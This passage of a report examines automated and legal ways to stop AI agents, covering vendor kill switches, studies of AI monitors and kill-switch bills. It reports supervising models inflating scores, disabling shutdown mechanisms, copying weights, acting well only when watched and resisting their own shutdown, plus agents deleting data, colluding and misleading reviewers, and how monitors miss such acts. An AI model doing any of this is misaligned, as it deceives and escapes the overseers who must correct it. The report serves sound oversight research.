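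Microsoft has worked on letting security products run outside the kernel. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reports that Microsoft planned to open a private preview in July 2025 to CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne and several other companies. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) describes the same plan. A preview lets these companies build and test new products, but it doesn't take their existing drivers out of the kernel. In August 2024, CrowdStrike wrote that robust security products still needed a kernel driver for at least some functions, and that significant work remained before they could do without one.

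When security software runs outside the kernel, Windows can keep running if the software breaks. A fault that would have crashed the machine (failing closed) instead leaves it running without protection (failing open). That is usually better for a shop's till than for a server that holds sensitive data. Malware that has reached the kernel can also attack the software more easily when the software runs outside it.

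Other changes make recovery easier. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* reports that Microsoft planned to release quick machine recovery, a tool for computers that can't start properly. Repairing such computers was the slowest part of the 2024 response. Directions on Microsoft, in an assessment updated in April 2026, expects the tool could help after an outage like CrowdStrike's.

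In 2026, Microsoft also began separating updates for its own product, Defender for Endpoint, from the monthly Windows updates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that the change started with Windows 10 in late May and that Microsoft expected to finish by autumn. Improvements can now arrive sooner, but more frequent updates create more opportunities for a bad one, so Microsoft needs the kind of staged rollout that CrowdStrike lacked.

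### Automatic isolation of machines and accounts

Security software can also isolate a machine. The computer stays on but loses most of its network connections, so an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. If the software detects signs that an account has been stolen, it can revoke the account's access. When the software does either without waiting for a person, it is acting as an automated overseer.

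Microsoft lets Defender customers choose programs or connections that will keep working on an isolated machine. A warehouse could use this to keep printing delivery labels while staff investigate. However, each exception leaves open a route that an intruder who controls the permitted program may be able to use.

CrowdStrike claims that when its software detects an AI agent misusing its permissions, the software triggers a second system that revokes the agent's access "before damage is done". Automatic revocation could have protected OpenAI's stored secrets, but it would have come too late to save PocketOS's database.

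A buyer would need independent figures on how often these systems isolate the wrong machine, how long they take to act and how quickly staff can reverse a mistake. If software wrongly isolated one machine in 1,000 each month, a company with 10,000 machines would have about ten cut off by mistake every month. The company could manage if all ten were laptops, but one might be the server that handles all its payments.

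These errors may also affect many machines at once. If a new rule mistakes a routine software update for an attack, every machine that installs the update could lose its connection within minutes. Limiting how many machines the software can isolate in an hour would reduce the damage. It would also slow the response to a real attack spreading across the company, so staff would need a quick way to raise the limit.

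### Commercial stop systems for AI agents

In late 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike launched or announced systems for restraining AI agents inside companies. The table summarises how the three vendors describe these systems.

| | What triggers a stop | What the agent loses | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | An administrator | The ability to run or restart, and access to the company network | Agents that the administrator hasn't selected |
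| Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions and related controls | Software that follows the company's policies | Some permissions or, at the highest risk levels, the ability to run | The employee's own access and often part of the agent's work |
| Nvidia's Sentry | An attempt to cross a set boundary | Connections outside its quarantine | Agents that have stayed within their boundaries |

CrowdStrike introduced its kill switch for AI agents on November 3, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike emphasises that an authorised administrator has to trigger it, so the switch speeds up enforcement but leaves the decision to a person.

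Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, argues that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop and stopping it in time. His company also sells security services, so he has an interest in pointing out gaps, but OpenAI's failure to act on its early warnings supports his argument.

At launch, the switch stopped agents only at CrowdStrike's AI Gateway, a central point through which a company can route traffic between its agents and their models. CrowdStrike planned to add stops on the computer "soon". The same announcement (CrowdStrike, 2026) criticised rival products that work only on the network, because they can't stop actions on the computer or detect an agent whose model runs locally. Until CrowdStrike adds stops on the computer, much the same criticism applies to its own switch. Like OpenAI's Control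 Room, the gateway may also fail to stop programs that the agent has already started.

It may also be unclear who should have the power to stop an agent. For agents built into business software, IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should decide. A customer may want to stop an agent that the supplier considers harmless, and a supplier that stops an agent for all its customers could interrupt services it knows little about.

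CrowdStrike's system for agents, Falcon Guardian, uses the same sensor that crashed in 2024. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises its presence on "hundreds of millions of devices" as an advantage. A company that already has the sensor can add agent controls without installing another privileged program. But one bad update could then disable both the company's computers and its means of stopping agents. At this scale, even a staged release has to start very small, because 1% of 200 million machines is 2 million, nearly a quarter of the number that crashed in 2024.

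Some of CrowdStrike's competitors already let software decide when to stop an agent. Trust3 AI's kill switch can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. This removes the wait for an administrator, but the usefulness of the automatic trigger depends on how well the score distinguishes dangerous agents from harmless ones.

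### Taking away only some permissions

Microsoft announced a more gradual approach, called Dynamic Permissions, on October 19. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, an agent has its own identity and starts without any permanent access. It receives only the access its task requires, and never more than its user has. These permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes.

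A second feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, continually estimates how risky the agent's behaviour is. A third, Dynamic Conditional Access, uses the estimate to restrict the agent. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) gives the example of an expense-processing agent that encounters suspicious instructions. If it then attempts something unrelated, the system can stop it from approving expenses but still let it review them. If the risk keeps rising, the system can isolate or stop the agent.

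This makes false alarms less harmful. If the agent reviews 200 claims a day and a false alarm blocks its approvals for a morning, employees wait longer for their money but the reviews still get done. Microsoft also says the company can contain an agent without locking out the employee who uses it, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.

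Limiting an agent to read access would prevent most accidental deletions and payments, but an agent that is stealing data can still do harm if it has a way to send the data out. For such an agent, the system would need to cut the network connection first.

Microsoft's controls can also require a person to approve an action. But the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system under review often determines when review is requested. Microsoft responds by putting the controls outside the model. Its vice president Nadim Abdo, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, said, "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority."

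### Putting the overseer on separate hardware

Nvidia's Sentry, launched on September 28, goes further by running on a separate chip from the agent, on the agent's only path to its model (NVIDIA, 2026). There it can inspect and block the agent's communications, even if the agent has taken control of the computer it runs on. Sentry also examines that computer's memory for signs of misbehaviour, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it is doing.

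Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*. This is plausible for a fixed rule, such as a ban on contacting an unapproved server. But the claim doesn't cover how long Sentry would take to recognise a theft in which each step is permitted.

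The rules also have to be right. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* says that organisations using Nvidia's platform must write their own rules. At PocketOS, a rule that repeated the token's permissions would have allowed the deletion, however secure the hardware enforcing it was.

Separate hardware avoids one of Falcon's weaknesses. A crash in the Windows kernel crashes the whole operating system, but software on the second processor can crash without crashing the operating system on the first. Such a crash could still cut off every agent whose traffic passes through the second processor. Sending a faulty rule to all of a company's Sentry processors at once could stop all its agents, so the company would need to test rule changes on a few machines first.

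## Experiments with AI models that supervise other models

An overseer that must judge an agent's conduct, instead of checking it against a fixed rule, will probably be an AI model. Experiments published in 2026 give reasons to doubt that such a model would judge faithfully. When researchers asked leading models to evaluate another model, some falsified the results to save it from shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. Other experiments found that models judge their own work too leniently, and that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

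### Peer preservation

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz call the protective behaviour peer preservation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports their experiments on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

Each model played a "critic agent" at a fictional company called OpenBrain, as Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The critic had to score another model's performance or manage the server files that held that model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model). Doing the task correctly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The critic had no instructions to prevent this. It learned about the other model, and about their past dealings, from documents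 it read while working.

The researchers found four kinds of misconduct:

- The critic gave the other model a better score than it deserved.
- It disabled the mechanism that would shut the other model down.
- It copied the other model's weights to a different server.
- It did the task correctly when it seemed to be monitored, but not otherwise.

Every model did at least some of these things, but the rates differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97%. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, reports that GPT-5.2 inflated scores and interfered with shutdowns at moderate rates but never copied weights. The highest figures come from the conditions that produced the most misconduct, so they aren't averages.

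The researchers also varied whether the other model had cooperated with the critic in the past. Critics protected uncooperative models too, but less often than cooperative ones. Past cooperation had no bearing on the score a model deserved, so the difference suggests that irrelevant information changed the critics' behavior. In the same tests, models resisted their own shutdown, and resisted more when another model was present.

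Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently from most of the others. It openly refused some tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An overseer that refuses to stop an agent isn't doing its job, but the refusal is visible, so the harness could pause the agent and call a person. If the overseer reports a false score instead, nobody knows to check.

The researchers don't know what causes the behaviour. Kahn lists several possible explanations from their paper, including role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that has given the models too broad an idea of harm. If the last explanation is right, a model might be more willing to pause an agent than to delete it, because a pause does less harm. The experiments didn't test this, because the other model faced shutdown or deletion rather than a pause.

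### How artificial the scenarios were

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that earlier findings about models scheming to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. According to Kahn, the risk of scheming fell to almost nothing without such language, which companies' real prompts almost never contained.

*SchemeArena* (2026) also found that adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four models. But the goal was to secure lasting access and make sure that people kept using the model, which is close to asking for scheming. Some scheming also occurred without any such goal or pressure.

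This criticism applies less to the peer preservation research. Dawn Song, who led it, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress a goal. The team also ran the weight-copying scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights there too. The harnesses made the software more realistic, but the situation was still contrived, because few companies give a supervising model a file about its working relationship with the agent it is watching.

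A well-designed overseer would also have less power than the critics had. Under the principle of least privilege, it would not be allowed to change the shutdown settings or move an agent's weights. This would prevent two of the four kinds of misconduct, but not false scores, because scoring is the overseer's job. Suppose a company stops any agent whose suspicion score exceeds 70 out of 100. If an agent deserves 80 and the overseer reports 60, the agent keeps running, and the overseer hasn't exceeded its permissions.

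Companies could look for false scores by giving the overseer test cases with known answers. The test cases would have to look like ordinary work, because some critics behaved well only when there were signs of monitoring. Dietrich proposes giving a model the same inputs with and without those signs and checking whether its answers differ.

He also proposes hiding the judged models' names from the model that judges them. He designed this for his own system, in which several models assess political statements, and hasn't tested it. Hiding names may achieve little for an overseer of AI agents, because it would still be clear that the agents are AI models. Withholding the history between the models has better support, because that history changed the critics' behaviour. But it probably wouldn't be enough, because critics protected even models they had worked badly with.

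The experiments don't show how an overseer would treat an agent that was attacking somebody, because the critics' tasks were to mark down poor performers and manage files. A model that spares a poor performer might still stop an agent that is stealing data, because letting the theft continue would harm people.

### Models that check their own work

A model can judge work leniently without trying to protect anyone. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models write code or carry out simulated computer tasks, then rate how correct or risky the result was. The models gave some ratings in the conversation where they had done the work, and others in a new conversation where the researchers presented the same work as supplied by the user.

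GPT-5 judged its own code more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where it wrote the code. Across random pairs of one working and one faulty piece of its code, it rated the working one higher about 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the researchers asked for the rating as a follow-up, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. GPT-5 gave higher ratings in the original conversation, especially to faulty code.

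Some of the errors were large. In one test, a model judging its own work was five times as likely to approve code written to follow malicious instructions planted in the project. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten, so a company can't fix the problem by saying that another model wrote it. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably help either. Starting a new conversation for each review largely solves the problem, but it takes more computation because the reviewer has to process the agent's record from the beginning.

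A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could miss the bias and think it safe to let the monitor review its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it distinguished working from faulty code 99% of the time, even in the formats that had misled GPT-5. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An overseer built on the same model as the agent may therefore be too lenient, even if it reviews the agent's work in a new conversation and isn't told that they are related.

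### Monitors weaker than the agent

A company may choose a weaker model as its overseer because it is cheaper or because the company trusts it more than its newest model. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open-weight models on code written by a much stronger one. The test contained 1,203 honest solutions to programming problems and 172 with a deliberate hidden flaw.

The monitors' skill varied widely. The best monitor's 20 most suspicious solutions were all flawed, as were 17 of the second best's 20. Six of the 24 monitors did no better than chance. Size was a poor guide to skill, because the largest model was among the weakest monitors. A company therefore has to test a monitor on the kind of harm it is supposed to detect, and can't assume that a generally capable model will detect it well.

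These results show that a weaker model can catch a stronger one in a short piece of code. Following an agent through hundreds of steps is probably harder, and Jha didn't test it.

Weak monitors also can't replace most of the human checking needed to measure how reliable an agent is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can reduce the amount of human-checked data needed by at most half, even after correcting for the judge's bias.

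### What a second monitor adds

Adding a second monitor can reduce the number of harmful actions that go undetected, but how much it helps depends on how often both monitors miss the same ones. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the overseer stops an agent when either raises an alarm. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 100. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all the harmful actions get past both. If it has the same blind spots as the first, it misses all 100, and the pair still misses 10%.

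Most pairs are somewhere in between. If *m* is the share of harmful actions each monitor misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then:

share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured such correlations among models that checked labels for online shops. The average was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.34 for models from different families. If monitors of AI agents had similar correlations, two that each miss 10% would perform as follows:

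| Pair of monitors | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same family | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

A second monitor from a different model family would thus catch well over half of the harmful actions the first one missed, but four times as many would get past both as multiplying their miss rates predicts.

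Requiring both monitors to flag an action before the overseer intervenes would reduce wrongful stops, but two independent monitors would then miss 19% of harmful actions, nearly twice as many as one monitor alone. A company could use different rules for different interventions, for example by holding an action when either monitor flags it and terminating the agent only when both do.

### How often models make the same mistakes

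Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. There were 51 questions (5.1%) that all nine models got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

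effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 provide about 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number with that correlation would provide only about 2.6.

Agreement among the models was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, which could make several models fail together, but differences in difficulty between questions explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

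*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten judges, whose votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The models in these studies judged text rather than agents' conduct, so the exact figures may not apply to an overseer. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that monitors are independent without measuring it.

Choosing a monitor from a different developer seems to help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. This fits the difference between families that *SynthAVE* measured. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

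In the study closest to an overseer's work, Jha found that groups of monitors with different origins detected no more flawed code than equally skilled groups with a common origin. Weak monitors often disagreed only because they made different mistakes, so a company that picks the monitors that disagree most could end up with weak ones.

A second monitor's skill can matter more than whether it comes from a different model family. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and the company can add either a model from the same family that also misses 10% or one from another family that misses 20%. With the correlations above, the pair would miss about 5.8% of harmful actions if the company added the same-family model and about 6.1% if it added the other.

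Groups of models can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges provided only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge. Jha cites work by Koran and colleagues, who created 12 monitors from one base model by varying its prompts and training. Of the varied five-monitor groups they formed from these, 94.6% beat a single stronger model at about the same cost. Kohli's panel, by contrast, only matched its best member or did worse. Jha's results suggest a reason for the difference. The benefit of combining monitors shrank as the individual monitors improved.

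*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, replacing two monitors with more capable ones would reduce each monitor's errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be common to both.

### When the overseer believes what it reads

An overseer that can recognise harm may still reach the wrong conclusion if something it reads persuades it. OpenAI's testers managed to mislead the reviewer in Codex, and Anthropic's classifier caught fewer overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages. In the peer-preservation experiments, a record of past cooperation had a similar effect, even though nobody wrote it as an argument for leniency.

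Withholding the agent's explanations from the supervisor removes one source of influence, but it can also remove evidence. Jha had to delete the comments from the code in his test because many named the hidden flaw. In the peer-preservation experiments, models wrote about their plans on a scratch pad they had been told nobody would monitor. Song concluded that companies should monitor their models' reasoning as well as their behaviour.

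Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments with agents that made market decisions and could collude with each other. Two small models read the agents' written reasoning and judged whether it suggested collusion. In one case, an agent subtly prompted to collude did so more when told that its thoughts would be monitored, but the two models found its reasoning no more suspicious. The finding is preliminary, and a stronger model might have noticed something, but it is a good reason not to clear an agent merely because its reasoning seems harmless.

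A company could use two monitors, one that sees only the agent's actions and one that also sees its reasoning, and pause the agent if either raises an alarm. The agent's reasoning could then trigger a pause but couldn't override an alarm from the first monitor, even if a persuasive explanation fooled the second. The two monitors might also make fewer of the same mistakes because they would have different information. The drawback is more false alarms, since agents sometimes consider a harmful action and then decide against it.

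### Simpler classifiers

Small classifiers could avoid some of these problems. A classifier trained to recognise one pattern doesn't read an agent's arguments or learn about its past cooperation, so it is less likely to be lenient. But it may miss anything unlike its training examples. OpenAI already uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity, but relies on more capable investigators to examine what they flag.

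*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests classifiers of this kind on groups of agents that vote on a decision. Some agents may secretly collude to push through a particular option. The monitor has access to each agent's public messages and internal activity, but not to the colluders' private channel.

The researchers mainly measure how much collusion the monitor catches when allowed one false alarm in every 100 honest episodes. At that rate, a company whose agents made 10,000 honest group decisions a day would get about 100 false alarms a day. The result also depends on whether the monitor has to decide before or after the vote. An investigator can use a warning that comes after the vote, but an overseer needs it early enough to stop the decision from taking effect.

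A simple check can usefully supplement a more capable monitor even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose a fixed rule misses 40% of harmful actions, an AI monitor misses 10%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 4%, about the same as two AI monitors from different families that each miss 10% and whose errors are correlated. A limit on how much data an agent can send out might be such a rule, because it works even if the AI monitor rates the agent's conduct as reasonable.

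## Laws and bills on who may stop an AI system

By late 2026, no US federal law required AI developers to keep a working way to shut down their most powerful systems. A House bill would impose that duty and let the government order a shutdown, while a Senate bill would leave shutdown decisions to the companies. European Union regulators can already order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. Lawmakers have given much less attention to automated stops, or to who pays when a stop turns out to be wrong.

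### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23. It covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Its duties would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update both definitions every year.

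Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. In the bill itself, throttling is one of several milder measures that DHS must consider when it writes the rules. Another is moving services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital that used a suspended model to schedule appointments could then keep scheduling them with last year's model.

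A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count as incidents:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

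Once DHS determines that an incident has occurred, it can order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. Before giving the order, DHS must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS verifies that the company has complied.

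This process is too slow for most emergencies an automated overseer would handle. An agent that takes one harmful action a second would take about 1.3 million in the 15 days allowed for a report. DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident sooner, but its power is better suited to harm that continues for days or to a company that refuses to stop its system.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", while OpenAI's agents were taking a test and ran on an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that this was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, because the agents had left that environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The sponsors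 probably did not have the attack in mind when they wrote the exclusion, since their copy of the bill dates from July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

For systems already in use, the definition of an incident may be too broad. An agent that deletes a small company's database against its instructions is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which would make the deletion an incident. DHS could then order action against the model behind the agent, even though thousands of other companies might be using that model without trouble. The requirement that orders be proportionate is the main protection against overreaction.

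DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. One day of the larger fine equals about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system. A company that earns $36.5 billion a year takes in $20 million in under five hours, so it could pay the fine every day and still lose less than by shutting down. But DHS could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

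The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then be one of the leaders of the House majority.

### The Senate bill and broader proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and would leave the company responsible for using the switch. On September 16, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected.

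Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in the House bill would exempt a small maker of such software, but the software would still stop working if it depended on a model that DHS had shut down. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because it could cause further delay.

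The day before, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills to advance. Prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described growing bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches. The law firm cautioned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

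A more drastic proposal would stop development rather than shut down a running system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the House version, companies could not train or modify advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This restriction would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Congress had referred both versions to committees.

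### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override a system's output and use a stop button or similar procedure to stop the system in a safe state. A system that controls water pumps, for example, might have to hand them over to a simpler controller before it stops.

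The EU has postponed these duties, and the first of them now apply from December 2027. Even then, they would probably not cover a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, because the Act does not list ordinary software development as a high-risk use.

Article 93 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a power closer to the one in the US House bill. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it.

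Withdrawing a model from the market does not necessarily stop the company from running it internally. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, but this duty may not cover internal models. OpenAI says the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was internal and never on the market, and according to The Next Web, it is unsettled whether the duty applied. EU law and the US House bill are both least certain to cover research systems, even though the largest agent incident of 2026 began in one.

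### The federal guidance on agent incidents

In the United States, the most direct official support for automated stops comes from voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA is responsible for civilian cyber security. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires the term in official communications.

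The agencies recommend a written policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, along with "infrastructure for automated enforcement". Developers should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They should expect agents to find weaknesses often and test their controls with both people and AI systems.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, shutdown policies should cover monitor failures and tampering as well as agent misconduct. Developers would then have to decide in advance whether a broken monitor should stop the agents it watches. Before restarting agents, developers should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. Such a check could have delayed OpenAI's July 7 restart of its cyber evaluations.

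The guidance concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker manipulates the agent through a prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they are not a control incident. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but an overseer needs to stop an agent that is copying customer records without waiting to learn whether an attacker manipulated it.

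Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued new guidance in December on defending against attackers who use AI agents.

### Whether a machine may make the decision

| Text | Who may order a stop | A stop that a machine decides on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House bill) | The company, or DHS after an incident | Allows it for the company's own stops, without mentioning it |
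| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate bill) | The company | Kennedy's description leaves this open |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system | Allows it, as long as people can also intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Does not address it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | The developer | Recommends automatic enforcement of a policy that people have written |

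None of these texts requires a company to let a machine decide when to stop an AI system. The guidance comes closest, but it most clearly supports fixed rules, such as pausing any agent that contacts an unapproved server. Using an AI model to judge whether an agent seems to be stealing data goes beyond such rules, because people have not defined in advance exactly what will trigger a stop.

The AI Kill Switch Act could still make automated overseers more effective. If an agent hid its actions from an automated overseer, the company would have to report the incident. In the peer-preservation experiments, some supervising models disabled another model's shutdown. The company might also have to report such an incident if it happened outside testing.

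Article 14 could limit an overseer's independence. An overseer that is itself an AI system and protects critical infrastructure may count as high-risk, and people would then have to be able to override it. That requirement would rule out a stop that nobody could reverse, but not one that takes effect before anyone reviews it.

### OpenAI's exchange with Congress

A law that lets companies decide when to stop their systems works only if somebody can check those decisions. On August 10, Casar led a request for OpenAI's logs and other information about its security incidents. OpenAI's reply described its work on automated shutdown but did not include the logs. Casar dates the reply to August 31, while The Next Web dates it to September 2.

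OpenAI had referred to its published reports and to the investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) objected that these researchers had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They therefore couldn't investigate the agents' first message board in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

Casar also listed questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. One was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop an agent. He asked for full answers by September 15.

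Publishing complete logs could expose stolen credentials or security weaknesses that other companies haven't fixed. That is a good reason to remove some details or share the logs in confidence, but not to withhold all of them from Congress. If a machine decides to stop an AI agent, the machine's log may be the only record of why.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS subpoena documents and testimony. But non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and DHS would have to report to Congress only after ordering a company to act. If a company stopped its own system and DHS issued no order, members of Congress might still have to rely on the company to volunteer information.

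Congress can also issue subpoenas itself. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that once Democrats control both chambers, they plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### Who pays for a wrongful or missed stop

The House bill punishes a company that can't stop its system, fails to report an incident or disobeys an order, but not one that has a working switch and uses it too late. A duty to maintain a switch would not have changed OpenAI staff's decision in June to let the suspicious evaluation continue.

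The bill also provides no compensation. Its fines go to the government, so anyone harmed by an AI system that should have been stopped would have to sue under other laws. A customer that lost business through a wrongful stop would have to rely on those laws or on its contract with the AI company.

How these losses are divided affects when a company will choose to stop an agent. As with OpenAI's monitors, let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *C* the cost of a wrongful stop and *H* the extra harm from failing to stop. If the company pays a share *a* of the first loss and a share *b* of the second, stopping is in its interest when:

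*p* > *aC* / (*aC* + *bH*)

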